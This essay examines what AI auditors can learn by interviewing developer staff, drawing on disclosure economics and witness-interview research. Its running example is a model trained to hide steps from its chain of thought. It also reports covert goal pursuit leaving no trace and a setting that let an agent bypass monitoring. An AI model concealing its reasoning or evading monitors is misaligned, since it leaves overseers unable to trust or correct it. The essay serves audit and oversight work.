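# What auditors can learn about an AI system by interviewing its developers

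## What a developer interview is and what it is compared with

AI auditing is the outside examination of AI systems and the companies that build them. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rigorous third-party check of whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and conduct meet the applicable standards. Under this definition, the auditor has "deep, secure access" to the company's confidential information. An auditor can get this information by testing the model, by reading the developer's records, or by questioning the people who did the work (a developer interview). How useful an interview is depends on what the auditor wants to know and what else the auditor can check.

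An auditor might ask whether the developer ever trained the model in a way that rewarded it for hiding its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of the model's motives. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model grades each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grade depends on the content of the chain of thought, the model can learn to leave certain steps out of the text while still acting on them. This can happen by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors in training configuration can put reward pressure on a model's reasoning and so make it less transparent.

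An auditor can learn little here from testing the finished model, because its chain of thought would look clean whether training had never touched the reasoning or had taught the model to keep it clean. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by the evaluator Apollo Research, note that covert pursuit of a second goal can increase during training and then leave no visible trace in the released model. Checkpoints, the versions of a model that the developer saves during training, would help more. The training code and configuration files would probably help most, because an auditor could see in them which text the grader received. But a large training run can involve many graders and practice environments, and an outsider may not know which files matter. The engineer who set up the run might be able to answer in one sentence, but if nobody noticed the error, the engineer might have no idea.

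### Interviews, questionnaires and checklists

An auditor is an outside person or body that assesses a developer's AI system or safety practices. Many writers say "evaluator", "assessor" or "reviewer" instead. In a developer interview, the auditor questions people who built, tested or ran the system, and can follow up on vague or surprising answers. It matters who is interviewed. In their list of the access a company might grant, Brundage and colleagues distinguish between interviews with staff about how processes work, interviews with the people who lead those processes, and interviews with executives and board members. They also list casual conversations.

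A written questionnaire takes less time to arrange than an interview and leaves a record that the auditor can later hold the company to. But the company can draft and clear each reply before sending it, and the auditor may never learn who supplied the information. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received updated answers to one of its questionnaires, along with access to the model and its raw chain of thought.

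An assurance checklist is a narrower tool, a fixed list of statements about a model that the auditor asks the developer to confirm, deny or qualify. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to such a checklist for GPT-5 made the evaluators more confident that their capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The tests produced the findings, and the evaluators relied on OpenAI's word for some of the assumptions behind them. For the question about hidden reasoning, a checklist item might read: "No reward in any training run for this model depended on the content of its chain of thought." A company takes a risk if it confirms such a precise statement and the statement is false. However, a checklist covers only what its writer thought of in advance.

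### Levels of direct access

With direct access, the auditor uses the model or the developer's systems without relying on what staff say about them. The most limited level is black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds intermediate signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations, which are the internal values the model computes as it runs. Direct access can also extend beyond the model to the training data, code, logs and company documents, including incident reports, records of computing use and board minutes.

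Outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), which also describes companies as growing more restrictive under competition. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. How far that holds seems to depend on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied their access to the target model, the number of queries and the computing power:

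- For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access.
- For catching a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input, access to the internals was decisive.
- For detecting lies by four large language models, the first step into the hidden layers brought the crucial gain, and more queries and computing power helped modestly.

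None of these tasks concerned a model's history. An auditor who has the weights still lacks a record of how the developer produced them, so for the question about hidden reasoning, the training files matter more than further study of the finished model.

The deepest form of access under discussion is employee-like access, which Charnock and colleagues describe as access to systems, staff and non-public information comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (alignment is the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Because it includes interviews, comparing interviewing with direct access partly means comparing an interview alone with an interview whose answers the auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a similar basis, using four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from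 the company. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

### What staff, records and tests can each answer

Code, configuration files and logs record most of how the developer made the model, and can preserve details that nobody remembers. Staff are still useful because they can tell the auditor which of thousands of files to open, and because some of what they know was never written down, such as why a team dropped a dataset or what it tried and gave up on. People use this tacit knowledge in their work but may not mention it unless prompted. Tests are the weakest source of facts about how the model was made, except where the auditor can run them on saved checkpoints.

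Auditors need tests to establish how a model behaves. Staff who have used the model for months can tell an auditor where to look, which may save a good deal of searching, but they can report only what they have observed in their own use. They usually cannot explain the behaviour either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining AI developers on how well they understand their own work. It asks for thorough understanding of design and implementation, but it does not expect anybody to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry as a whole cannot.

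Staff are the natural source for how the company works in practice, such as whether anybody reads the monitoring system's alerts and who can overrule the safety team. A written policy shows only how the company meant these things to work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups interviews with walkthroughs and incident records as evidence of how well controls operate, and cautions that some other material gives "stated intent rather than evidence of real behavior". Tests can also answer some of these questions. For example, an auditor can send a suspicious action through the monitoring system and see whether anyone reacts.

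The question about hidden reasoning concerns the first kind of fact, how the developer made the model. A related question about company practice is whether anybody would have caught the error. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic reviews its training environments before use, has not quantified how well its review process works, and knows that some problematic environments got through. An auditor can learn a lot from this admission, which a test of the model would not have revealed.

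### How an answer can fail

If an auditor asks three engineers the question and all of them say no, one of them may have answered without knowing. This is a growing problem, because AI now does much of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised and approved the output.

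The proposed remedy, a comprehension audit, is itself a kind of interview. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and has the people responsible explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If they fail, work on it stops until they have fixed the problem. The audit tests whether respondents know the subject, which ordinary interviewers take for granted, so it would also show the auditor how much weight to give their other answers. The team has to meet the standard together, because no single engineer can explain every part of a large project. For the same reason, an engineer who answers "no" to a question about a whole training run can speak only for the parts they know.

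The second engineer may know the answer but withhold it. Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier work by Homewood and others, attribute withheld or altered information to psychological concerns, organisational influences and legal considerations. Fear of losing one's job is an obvious example. An engineer can also withhold information without lying by giving an evasive answer, which avoids the question by changing the subject, leaving something out, or making a true statement meant to mislead.

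The third engineer may be informed and honest, but the auditor may have asked the wrong question. If the auditor asked "Do you train on the chain of thought?", an engineer thinking of the company's policy could truthfully say that the policy forbids it. But a grader model may have read and scored whole transcripts, including the reasoning. This is plausible because developers make extensive use of their own models as graders, but the engineer would have to make the connection unprompted. A follow-up question about exactly what each grader could see would reveal this. It would not help with the engineer who does not know, since the auditor would need to ask a colleague or check the files, and it may not help much with the one who will not say.

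### The proposal for regular interviews

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early and specific case for interviewing the staff of frontier AI companies. They asked whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency, and worked through three scenarios: loss of control after AI speeds up AI research, theft of a powerful model's weights, and biological weapons that someone develops with a publicly released model. In the loss-of-control and biological scenarios, company employees are among the first to see the danger. The first recommendation is therefore that a government agency hold regular interviews with employees; the authors suggest monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers. The interviewers would ask about:

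- the most impressive capabilities that staff have seen;
- how far AI is accelerating research and development;
- the capabilities that most concern them for national security;
- the company's safety plans and safety culture.

The authors cite interviews by nuclear and aviation regulators as a model. They also refer to a companion paper by Wasil, Berglund, Reed, Plueckebaum and Smith, *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Through Semi-Structured Interviews* (2024). In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from prepared topics but can depart from them.

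Their argument depends on a gap in reporting duties. The executive order then in force required developers to send the government the results of safety tests, but a company had no duty to report a dangerous capability that researchers noticed during development, outside any formal test. Scheduled interviews would also help in the loss-of-control scenario, where worried employees do not know whom to contact.

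This argument supports using interviews as early warning, and it rests on scenarios rather than trials of interviewing. An agency that wants leads can tolerate a fair number of wrong answers because it will investigate each lead anyway. An auditor who has to certify that something never happened needs much more from the same interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists interviews with researchers and officials among the ways to find covert projects, along with whistleblowers and polygraphs. For organisations that have declared their work, it lists auditors, code review and record-keeping.

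### Infrastructure, personnel and documents

Charnock and colleagues treat interviews as one part of an embedded assessment, in which evaluators with employee-like access typically work in the developer's offices. They divide the evidence for these assessments into infrastructure, personnel and documentation.

Infrastructure means the live systems, such as monitoring tools, code, training environments and the sandboxes that confine AI agents. With access to these, evaluators can test whether a safeguard works from end to end. At Anthropic, for instance, a METR evaluator found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. Staff could have told an interviewer about that flaw only if they had known of it. However, this access exposes valuable trade secrets to evaluators, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Documentation lets evaluators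 check the company's own assessments, and may reveal that a reassuring result came from weak test attacks. Companies hesitate to hand it over partly because a court could later compel disclosure, and preparing it takes legal and other staff time.

Personnel access covers interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messaging channels. Charnock and colleagues see its main benefit as knowledge that formal documents are unlikely to contain, including where staff see gaps in the safety systems. Evaluators can follow up on an unexpected finding immediately. A step-by-step demonstration can help them design better tests, and a meeting can show them whether the company follows its written process for deployment decisions.

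Giving an auditor access to employees and internal messages takes staff time. The developer also loses some control over what it discloses, since an employee may reveal sensitive or out-of-scope matters, including concerns never raised with management. An auditor will consider some of these disclosures a benefit. Messaging channels are hard to share selectively because they mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy. When an auditor is present, employees may also censor themselves or move delicate discussions to a channel the auditor cannot see.

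Charnock and colleagues conclude that most assessments will have to combine all three sources. They also expect staff access to make evaluators more confident that the company is withholding nothing important, because evaluators can compare the formal account with what individuals report. This comparison is informative only to the extent that the two accounts could have differed. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company with notice of a visit can curate documents and influence how its staff behave. If everyone the auditor meets has had the same briefing, their agreement adds little, and the auditor still has to look for evidence that nobody prepared for the visit, such as a log or a configuration file.

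## How much an answer can prove: the theory of disclosure

An auditor who asks whether a forbidden training step took place usually has some idea beforehand of how likely it is. How far the answer should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of hearing this answer if the step happened, divided by the probability of hearing it if the step did not happen. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, bases a theory of disclosure on the form of Bayes' theorem that uses this ratio:

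odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the step happened divided by the probability that it did not. If the auditor was equally likely to hear the answer whether or not the step happened, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer provides no evidence.

In an example with invented numbers, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the step happened, which is odds of 0.25. If it did not happen, staff would deny it 98% of the time and give confused or hedged replies the other 2%. If it did happen, they would deny it 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. One denial reduces the odds to about 0.10, a probability of about 9%.

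If staff would deny a real event 90% of the time, the ratio rises to about 0.92 and one denial leaves the probability at about 19%. How much a denial proves therefore depends on how often staff would deny a real event. The auditor hears the same words whether that rate is high or low, and can only estimate it from what the respondent could have seen and how much an admission would harm them.

Admissions are much stronger evidence than denials. With the original numbers, a respondent fails to deny the step 60% of the time if it happened and 2% of the time if it did not. Anything other than a denial is therefore 30 times as likely if the step happened, and raises the probability that it did from 20% to about 88%. This asymmetry is one reason interviews seem better suited to early warning than to certification.

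It also matters why staff would deny a real event. Suppose the 40% consists of 25% who never learned of the step and deny it in good faith, and 15% who know and conceal it. Even if the auditor could make everyone honest, the 25% would still deny it, and one denial would leave a probability of about 6% that the step happened. In this example, ignorance limits what the interview can show more than dishonesty does.

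### When a second denial adds something

In the original example, a second denial reduces the probability from about 9% to about 4% if the two answers are independent. Independent here means that, to someone who already knows whether the training step took place, one person's answer gives no further clue to the other's. To update on the second denial using Bayes' theorem, the auditor needs the probability of that denial given the first. The auditor can reuse the figures of 40% and 98% only if the first denial does not change them.

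If both people rely on the same mistaken memo, the second would repeat it whether or not the step happened. The second answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the step happened stays at 9%. If their sources overlap only partly, a second denial lowers the probability, but by less than an independent denial would. For example, if the step happened and the first person denied it, suppose the second would also deny it 70% of the time. The probability then falls to about 7%.

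Interviewing more people cannot overcome an error they all share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, if the step happened, everyone at the company believes the same wrong account of it. Then even if everyone the auditor interviews denies the step happened, the probability that it did cannot fall below about 2.4%, however many people that is.

Even when people are interviewed separately, their answers may not be independent, because they may have the same source. An auditor should therefore ask each respondent how they know, and choose people whose knowledge comes from different sources. For the question about hidden reasoning, the auditor might interview the engineer who wrote the grader and someone who has read the transcripts it scored. Two managers who both received the grader team's summary would add much less.

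### Cheap talk

The likelihood ratio does not specify how often an informed person would conceal the truth. Economists have studied this mainly through models of cheap talk, in which a speaker can make any statement, true or false, without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message. The action affects both of them, but they prefer different actions. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. This range can be narrower when their interests are closer.

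Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simple version in the laboratory. The sender saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice was above it by a fixed gap. An auditor can think of the true number as a safety score and the gap as the developer's interest in a flattering estimate.

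With a gap of 0.5, the sender does best by telling the truth. A sender who sees a 1 would like the receiver to choose 1.5, so a receiver who believes the truth chooses 0.5 too low, while one who believes a claim of 3 chooses 1.5 too high. With a gap of 2, a sender who sees a 3 would like the receiver to choose 5, and so has a reason to claim a 5. A receiver who understands this cannot assume that a claim of 5 is true. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for each gap that Cai and Wang used.

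| Gap between interests | What the sender can credibly convey | Receiver's choice | Predicted correlation between truth and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | The number reported | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Either 1–3 or 5–9 | 2 or 7 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Either 1 or 3–9 | 1 or 6 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Nothing | 5 | 0 |

As the gap widened, senders passed on less information and receivers relied on it less, but the messages remained more informative than the theory allows. With a gap of 4, where the messages should have been worthless, the true number behind a message of "5" averaged 3.25. In about 44% of cases the true number was 1, and it was 7 or 9 in only about 11%. A receiver could still learn something by treating the message as an exaggeration. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed what they heard. Participants showed no clear sign of learning over a session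 of 31 rounds.

This gives some reason to expect that engineers will sometimes answer honestly against their employer's interest. The effect may not be the same size for engineers, because the players risked points in a game, while an engineer may risk a job. An engineer may also have moral concerns about the subject of the interview, which players don't have about a random number.

A yes-or-no question about a forbidden step can be a harder case than this game, because the respondent may want the auditor to hear "no" whatever the facts are. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) points out that no equilibrium is informative if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. A denial from such a person has a likelihood ratio of 1. Real interviews escape this result to the extent that employees do not share all of the company's interests or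 are deterred from lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with the second possibility, which lies between cheap talk and models in which nobody can lie. The deterrent has to be conscience or the risk of exposure, and that risk is small if the auditor can judge only by the respondent's manner, since people are poor at detecting lies that way.

Wolitzky's notes also suggest that comparisons can be easier to answer honestly than questions about overall quality. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and earns the same from selling either. The buyer would learn nothing from a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, learning which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and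 also benefits the buyer. An auditor could ask which of two safeguards is weaker. But Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, since even a slight preference between the options could determine the answer. An engineer who built one of the safeguards may well have such a preference.

### Why silence can be bad news

The theory changes considerably when the auditor can check the developer's claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. They found that a seller facing rational buyers will disclose everything, even bad news. Economists call this process unravelling.

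Suppose a developer has run a safety test and holds a log showing 0, 1, 2 or 3 serious failures, with each number equally likely. The developer can show the log or withhold it, and wants the auditor to expect as few failures as possible.

1. If every developer kept the log back, the auditor would expect the average, 1.5 failures. A developer with 0 or 1 would do better by showing the log.
2. The auditor now knows that a silent developer has 2 or 3 failures, and expects 2.5. A developer with 2 would do better by showing the log.
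3. Only a developer with 3 failures has no reason to show it, so the auditor treats silence as 3.

Vague claims unravel in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller says a box holds at least six apples. The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". An auditor who hears that a test produced "no more than two" serious failures should assume it produced two.

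Milgrom also considers a case that resembles an audit with little time. If a buyer can take in only a few of the facts a seller holds, the seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. By the same reasoning, if a developer picks five of fifty test results to discuss, the auditor should assume that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of the five.

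The theory of disclosure applies only to claims that somebody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor, whose class standing or number of malpractice suits can be verified, while the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. Similarly, an auditor would find "We take care not to train on the chain of thought" harder to verify than "The grader's input excluded the reasoning, and this configuration file shows it."

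Asking for a checkable answer can help with ignorance as well as dishonesty, because the respondent has to open the file before answering. If this cut the chance that staff would deny a real event from 40% to 10%, one denial would lower the probability in the earlier example to about 2.5%, which is lower than it would be after two independent ordinary denials.

### When silence is ambiguous

The argument for unravelling depends on several assumptions:

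- The developer knows the answer, and the auditor knows this.
- The developer can prove a true claim at little cost, and cannot get away with a false one.
- Disclosure does the developer no harm except through the auditor's opinion.
- The auditor can tell when the developer is holding something back.
- The auditor draws the sceptical conclusion, and the developer expects this.

AI developers often do not know the answer. They may never have run the test or looked at the result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, modelled the equivalent problem for investors, who cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. In the safety log example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the log exists, and that a developer without one cannot prove it. Developers with 2 or 3 failures now keep quiet, because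 they can pass for developers without a log. The auditor should therefore expect about 1.8 failures from a silent developer. This estimate is too low for a developer with 3 failures, and it makes a developer that never ran the test look worse than average.

Jung and Kwon also describe how concealment can be exposed. If investors learn bad news from another source, and the managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than they seem, the managers evidently had that information all along. An auditor could watch for the same pattern. If a company says it has no record of a training run, then finds one as soon as the auditor discovers a worrying log, its earlier answer was at best careless.

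Trade secrets undermine a different assumption, that disclosure is otherwise harmless. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Suppose that showing the safety log would also reveal a valuable training method, and that any developer would rather have the auditor expect two extra failures than reveal it. Then every developer withholds the log, even one with a perfect result, and the auditor can no longer learn anything from silence. A reader of a published audit has the same problem with a redacted passage.

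The assumption that auditors can detect withholding is also doubtful. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. An auditor can notice that a developer has declined a direct question, but may never learn of a test that nobody mentioned. Direct access to an index of test runs would help, even if the auditor had no time to read the results.

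### Receivers who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people draw the sceptical conclusion from silence. In the game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed about undisclosed information. Their answers let the experimenters distinguish mistaken beliefs about silence from poor choices of action.

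Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was a sign of bad news. Unravelling stopped short of full disclosure because many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. The senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, which suggests that they kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

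Receivers were too trusting when they had no repeated feedback. Auditors seem likely to be in that position, since they may not learn for years, if ever, what a developer left out. They have some advantages over the players, such as professional training and the chance to ask again. But a developer's silence can have more innocent explanations than the game allowed, and the developer can always offer one.

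### Making a refusal informative

A refusal also counts as an answer and has its own likelihood ratio, which the auditor can influence by changing the request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor asks for the complete training configuration. A developer with something to hide would refuse 60% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 30% of the time to protect its methods. The ratio is 2, so a refusal raises the probability of the forbidden step from 20% to about 33%.

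The auditor could ask instead to see only the part of the file that determines what the grader reads, on the company's own computer, without taking a copy. If an innocent developer would refuse this only 5% of the time and a guilty one would still refuse 60% of the time, a refusal is 12 times as likely from a guilty developer and raises the probability of guilt to 75%. Narrow requests therefore make it easier for an innocent developer to clear itself and leave a guilty one with fewer excuses.

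To use refusals in this way, the auditor has to write them down, with the exact request, the reason given and any substitute the company offered. The auditor should record "we don't know" and "we can't tell you" separately, because the first can be followed up by asking who would know and the second by proposing a more confidential way to look. The auditor will also have a record of any document the company said it did not have, in case it later appears.

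## Experiments on question design and time pressure

Staff who want to help an auditor can still give wrong or incomplete answers. They may misread the question, forget a detail, or leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention. Psychologists have studied these problems for decades, mostly by showing volunteers a short film of a crime and then questioning them about it, which lets the researchers check every answer against the film. Most of the findings therefore concern memory for an event that people witnessed once. An engineer who has worked on a system for months has more to remember and has probably discussed it with colleagues, but can often open a file to check. Findings about how people understand questions should still apply fairly well to interviews with engineers, though the percentages reported in these studies are less likely to.

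### Open, closed, leading and compound questions

An open question, such as "How does the grader work?", lets respondents decide what to say. A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, often just yes and no. The Australian Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing* explains that people answering an open question have to recall the details and arrange them into an account that a stranger can follow. With a yes-or-no question, they only have to recognise whether the suggested detail is right. This makes closed questions quicker to answer, and easier to answer without knowing.

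Ibabe and Sporer (2004), in *How you ask is what you get*, showed 62 students a film of a robbery and gave each of them 32 questions in one of three forms. The students answered 74.1% of open questions correctly, 73.0% of true-false questions and 66.5% of questions with four options. A student who remembered nothing would get about half of the true-false questions right by guessing, but few of the open ones, so a correct answer to an open question is better evidence that the respondent knows. The students were also less confident in their correct answers to open questions, so an auditor should not dismiss an answer to an open question because it sounds hesitant.

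People seem to judge their own accuracy better when they choose what to report. *Eyewitness confidence in the interviewing context* (Caso, 2024) describes earlier research in which adults were more accurate in free recall than on focused questions, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

When asked open questions, people leave out what they are unsure of. *Interviewing Witnesses*, by Brewer, Vagadia and colleagues (2018), tested a partial remedy, which was to require witnesses to give general answers instead of precise ones. Witnesses then gave a substantial amount of accurate information that they had not volunteered in open interviews. An engineer who has forgotten exactly how many graders read the model's reasoning might not mention it, but could still know whether it was a handful or most of them.

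A leading question suggests its own answer or assumes a fact that nobody has established. Loftus (1975) showed that such questions can alter what people later remember. In one experiment, participants watched a film of a car accident, and some were asked how fast the car was going "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. A week later, about 17% of this group said they had seen one, compared with about 3% of those whose question didn't mention a barn. An auditor's question such as "When did the safety team review this grader?" is leading if the auditor doesn't yet know whether any review took place. An engineer who was unsure may leave the interview believing that one did, and then tell the next auditor so.

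The evidence on leading questions is mixed. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026), in *Enhancing police interviews*, questioned 198 adults online about a filmed incident. Participants averaged 6.15 on questions that pushed them towards an answer ("The onlooker didn't call for help, did he?") and 7.13 on neutral closed questions, a fairly small gap. In some other experiments, leading questions did no harm, possibly because participants became suspicious of the questioner. Engineers may be hard to mislead about code they wrote, but the danger is probably greater for matters they know second-hand, such as what another team approved.

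*When lawyers question children* compared the complicated questions that lawyers use in court with simple questions of the same length. It tested 30 people each from kindergarten, fourth grade, ninth grade and college, and the complicated questions confused all four groups. Questions with several parts and mutually exclusive answers were the hardest, but negatives, double negatives and difficult vocabulary also caused significant problems.

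Adults often do not say so when a question confuses them, and mock witnesses in similar experiments rarely asked the questioner to explain. Some apparently remembered the detail correctly but gave the wrong answer because they could not work out whether "yes" or "no" matched their memory. Answers were more accurate when the witness added a few words of explanation. An auditor who asks for a sentence along with each yes or no would catch many of these mistakes, and it would take little extra time.

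### Why the free account comes first

Guidance on interviewing witnesses usually recommends starting with a free account, in which the witness describes what happened without interruption, and asking questions afterwards. Kontogianni, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more about this…*, measured what the later questions add. Fifty volunteers watched an 80-second film of a robbery and wrote an account of it. An interviewer then asked each volunteer three to five open questions based on what they had written. For example, if a volunteer had mentioned a leader, the interviewer asked to hear more about that person.

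The follow-up answers supplied roughly a fifth of all the details, but only 60% of those details were correct, compared with 83% in the free accounts. In a second experiment, with 60 volunteers, the interviewer reminded half of them to be accurate before they answered the follow-up questions. Accuracy was still lower in the follow-up answers, at 75%, compared with 87.5% in the free accounts.

Based on the first experiment's figures, about 80 of every 100 details would come from the free account and 20 from the follow-up questions. About 14 of the 80 would be wrong, as would about 8 of the 20. The follow-ups are still worth asking, because most of the details they produce are true and the auditor would otherwise miss them. But the auditor should note which details came only in response to a question and check those first.

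Kontogianni and colleagues attribute the difference to the control people have over a free account. People can leave out whatever they doubt, so what they do say is usually right. When an interviewer presses for more, they lower their standard and report memories they are less sure of. An engineer who wants to seem helpful or competent could easily do the same.

Another reason to ask specific questions late is that they reveal what the auditor is worried about. An engineer who has been asked about rewards on the chain of thought may organise all their other answers around that concern. The auditor can also no longer find out whether the engineer would have raised the subject unprompted.

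Asking for the free account first may have a drawback, because recalling an event can make people more likely to accept false information they meet afterwards (*Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall*). This is a reason not to follow an engineer's account with a summary of what colleagues said. If the auditor has to raise a contradiction, it is safer to do so at the end and to show the engineer the original document.

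### The cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman combined many of these ideas in the cognitive interview, a method for questioning cooperative witnesses. It rests on a theory of memory as a network, in which recalling one thing makes connected things easier to recall. A detail that one prompt fails to bring back may respond to another. The interview runs roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and explains that the witness should do most of the talking. The witness should report everything, including fragments, but should not guess.
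2. The witness mentally returns to the scene and pictures the surroundings, sounds and feelings of the time. Psychologists call this context reinstatement.
3. The witness gives a free account without interruption.
4. The interviewer asks open questions about parts of the account, using the witness's own words and following the witness's order instead of a script.
5. The witness tries again by a different route, for example by recalling events in reverse order or from another person's position.
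6. The interviewer goes over the account with the witness, who can correct it or add to it.

*The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis by Köhnken, Milne, Memon and Bull, combined 55 comparisons between cognitive interviews and control interviews, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. The effect size for correct details was 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 81% of people in a control interview. The effect size for incorrect details was 0.28, which puts the average person above about 61% of the control group. Since correct details and errors both increased, the proportion of details that were correct was similar, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in control interviews. Memon, Meissner and Fraser reviewed 25 years of this research in 2010 and also found a large increase in correct details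 and a small increase in errors.

Such an increase would be very useful to an auditor who wants leads. The auditor would also have more wrong details to check, but the proportion of details that are wrong would not rise.

Mentally returning to the scene may not help everyone. Cooke and Wheatcroft gave some participants recorded instructions to do this, and the accuracy of their free recall did not improve significantly. Participants aged 18–33 who heard the instructions reported an average of 4.1 invented or distorted details, compared with about 1.6 among older participants who heard the same recording. Cooke and Wheatcroft recommend a stronger warning against making details up. Their result applies only to this component, delivered online with nobody present, not to the full interview.

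An auditor may not need to ask engineers to imagine the setting in which they worked, because records of it often survive. An engineer could look at the code as it stood on the day of the training run, or at the messages the team exchanged that week. To recall events in reverse order, the engineer can start from the released model and work back through each stage of training, saying what went into it.

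### Why experts leave things out

People who perform a task often enough stop attending to its separate steps and carry them out largely without thinking. So when asked to describe the task, they describe only part of it and do not notice the gaps.

Richard Clark and co-authors measured such omissions by surgeons in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared recordings of the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from interviews with three other surgeons.

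| Type of step | Number on the list | Average share that the experts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to perform only 13% of the actions, even though they were teaching and so had good reason to be complete.

The three experts then described the operation again in a cognitive task analysis, a type of interview designed to uncover the knowledge and decisions behind a skilled performance. They mentioned 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% after the interviewer's prompts. Prompting recovered about 11 steps, but the experts still left out about 15.

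The exact percentages mean little because they come from only three experts and five decision steps. The list of steps also came from the same type of interview, so it would not include a step that every surgeon overlooks. The share of omissions may differ for AI engineers, whose work relies less on practised hand movements and leaves more written records. Those records preserve many of the engineers' actions but often omit their decisions, including why an engineer judged a sudden rise in reward to be harmless. An auditor who asks only for a description of the process could easily miss those decisions.

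Another cause, as Kontogianni and colleagues point out, is that respondents may not know which details the questioner considers relevant. An auditor can help by naming the subject of the interview, but should avoid naming the suspected fault. For example, the auditor can say "I'm interested in everything the graders could see" to show an engineer what to include without suggesting an answer.

### Incidents, walk-throughs and demonstrations

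The critical decision method starts from a difficult incident the expert handled personally. The interviewer hears the story, sets out a timeline, and identifies the points where the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, which options they considered, and what a less experienced person might have missed. An incident is useful because it interrupts routine, so the expert had to think consciously at the time and has something to remember.

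For an auditor, the weakness of this method is that it covers only problems that somebody noticed. A walk-through of ordinary work can fill some of the gap. For *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia during operations, researchers wrote scenarios based on their earlier observations, charted the tasks that overlapped at each moment, and asked experts to reflect on them. An auditor could draw a similar chart of a training run and ask the engineer what people were checking at each stage.

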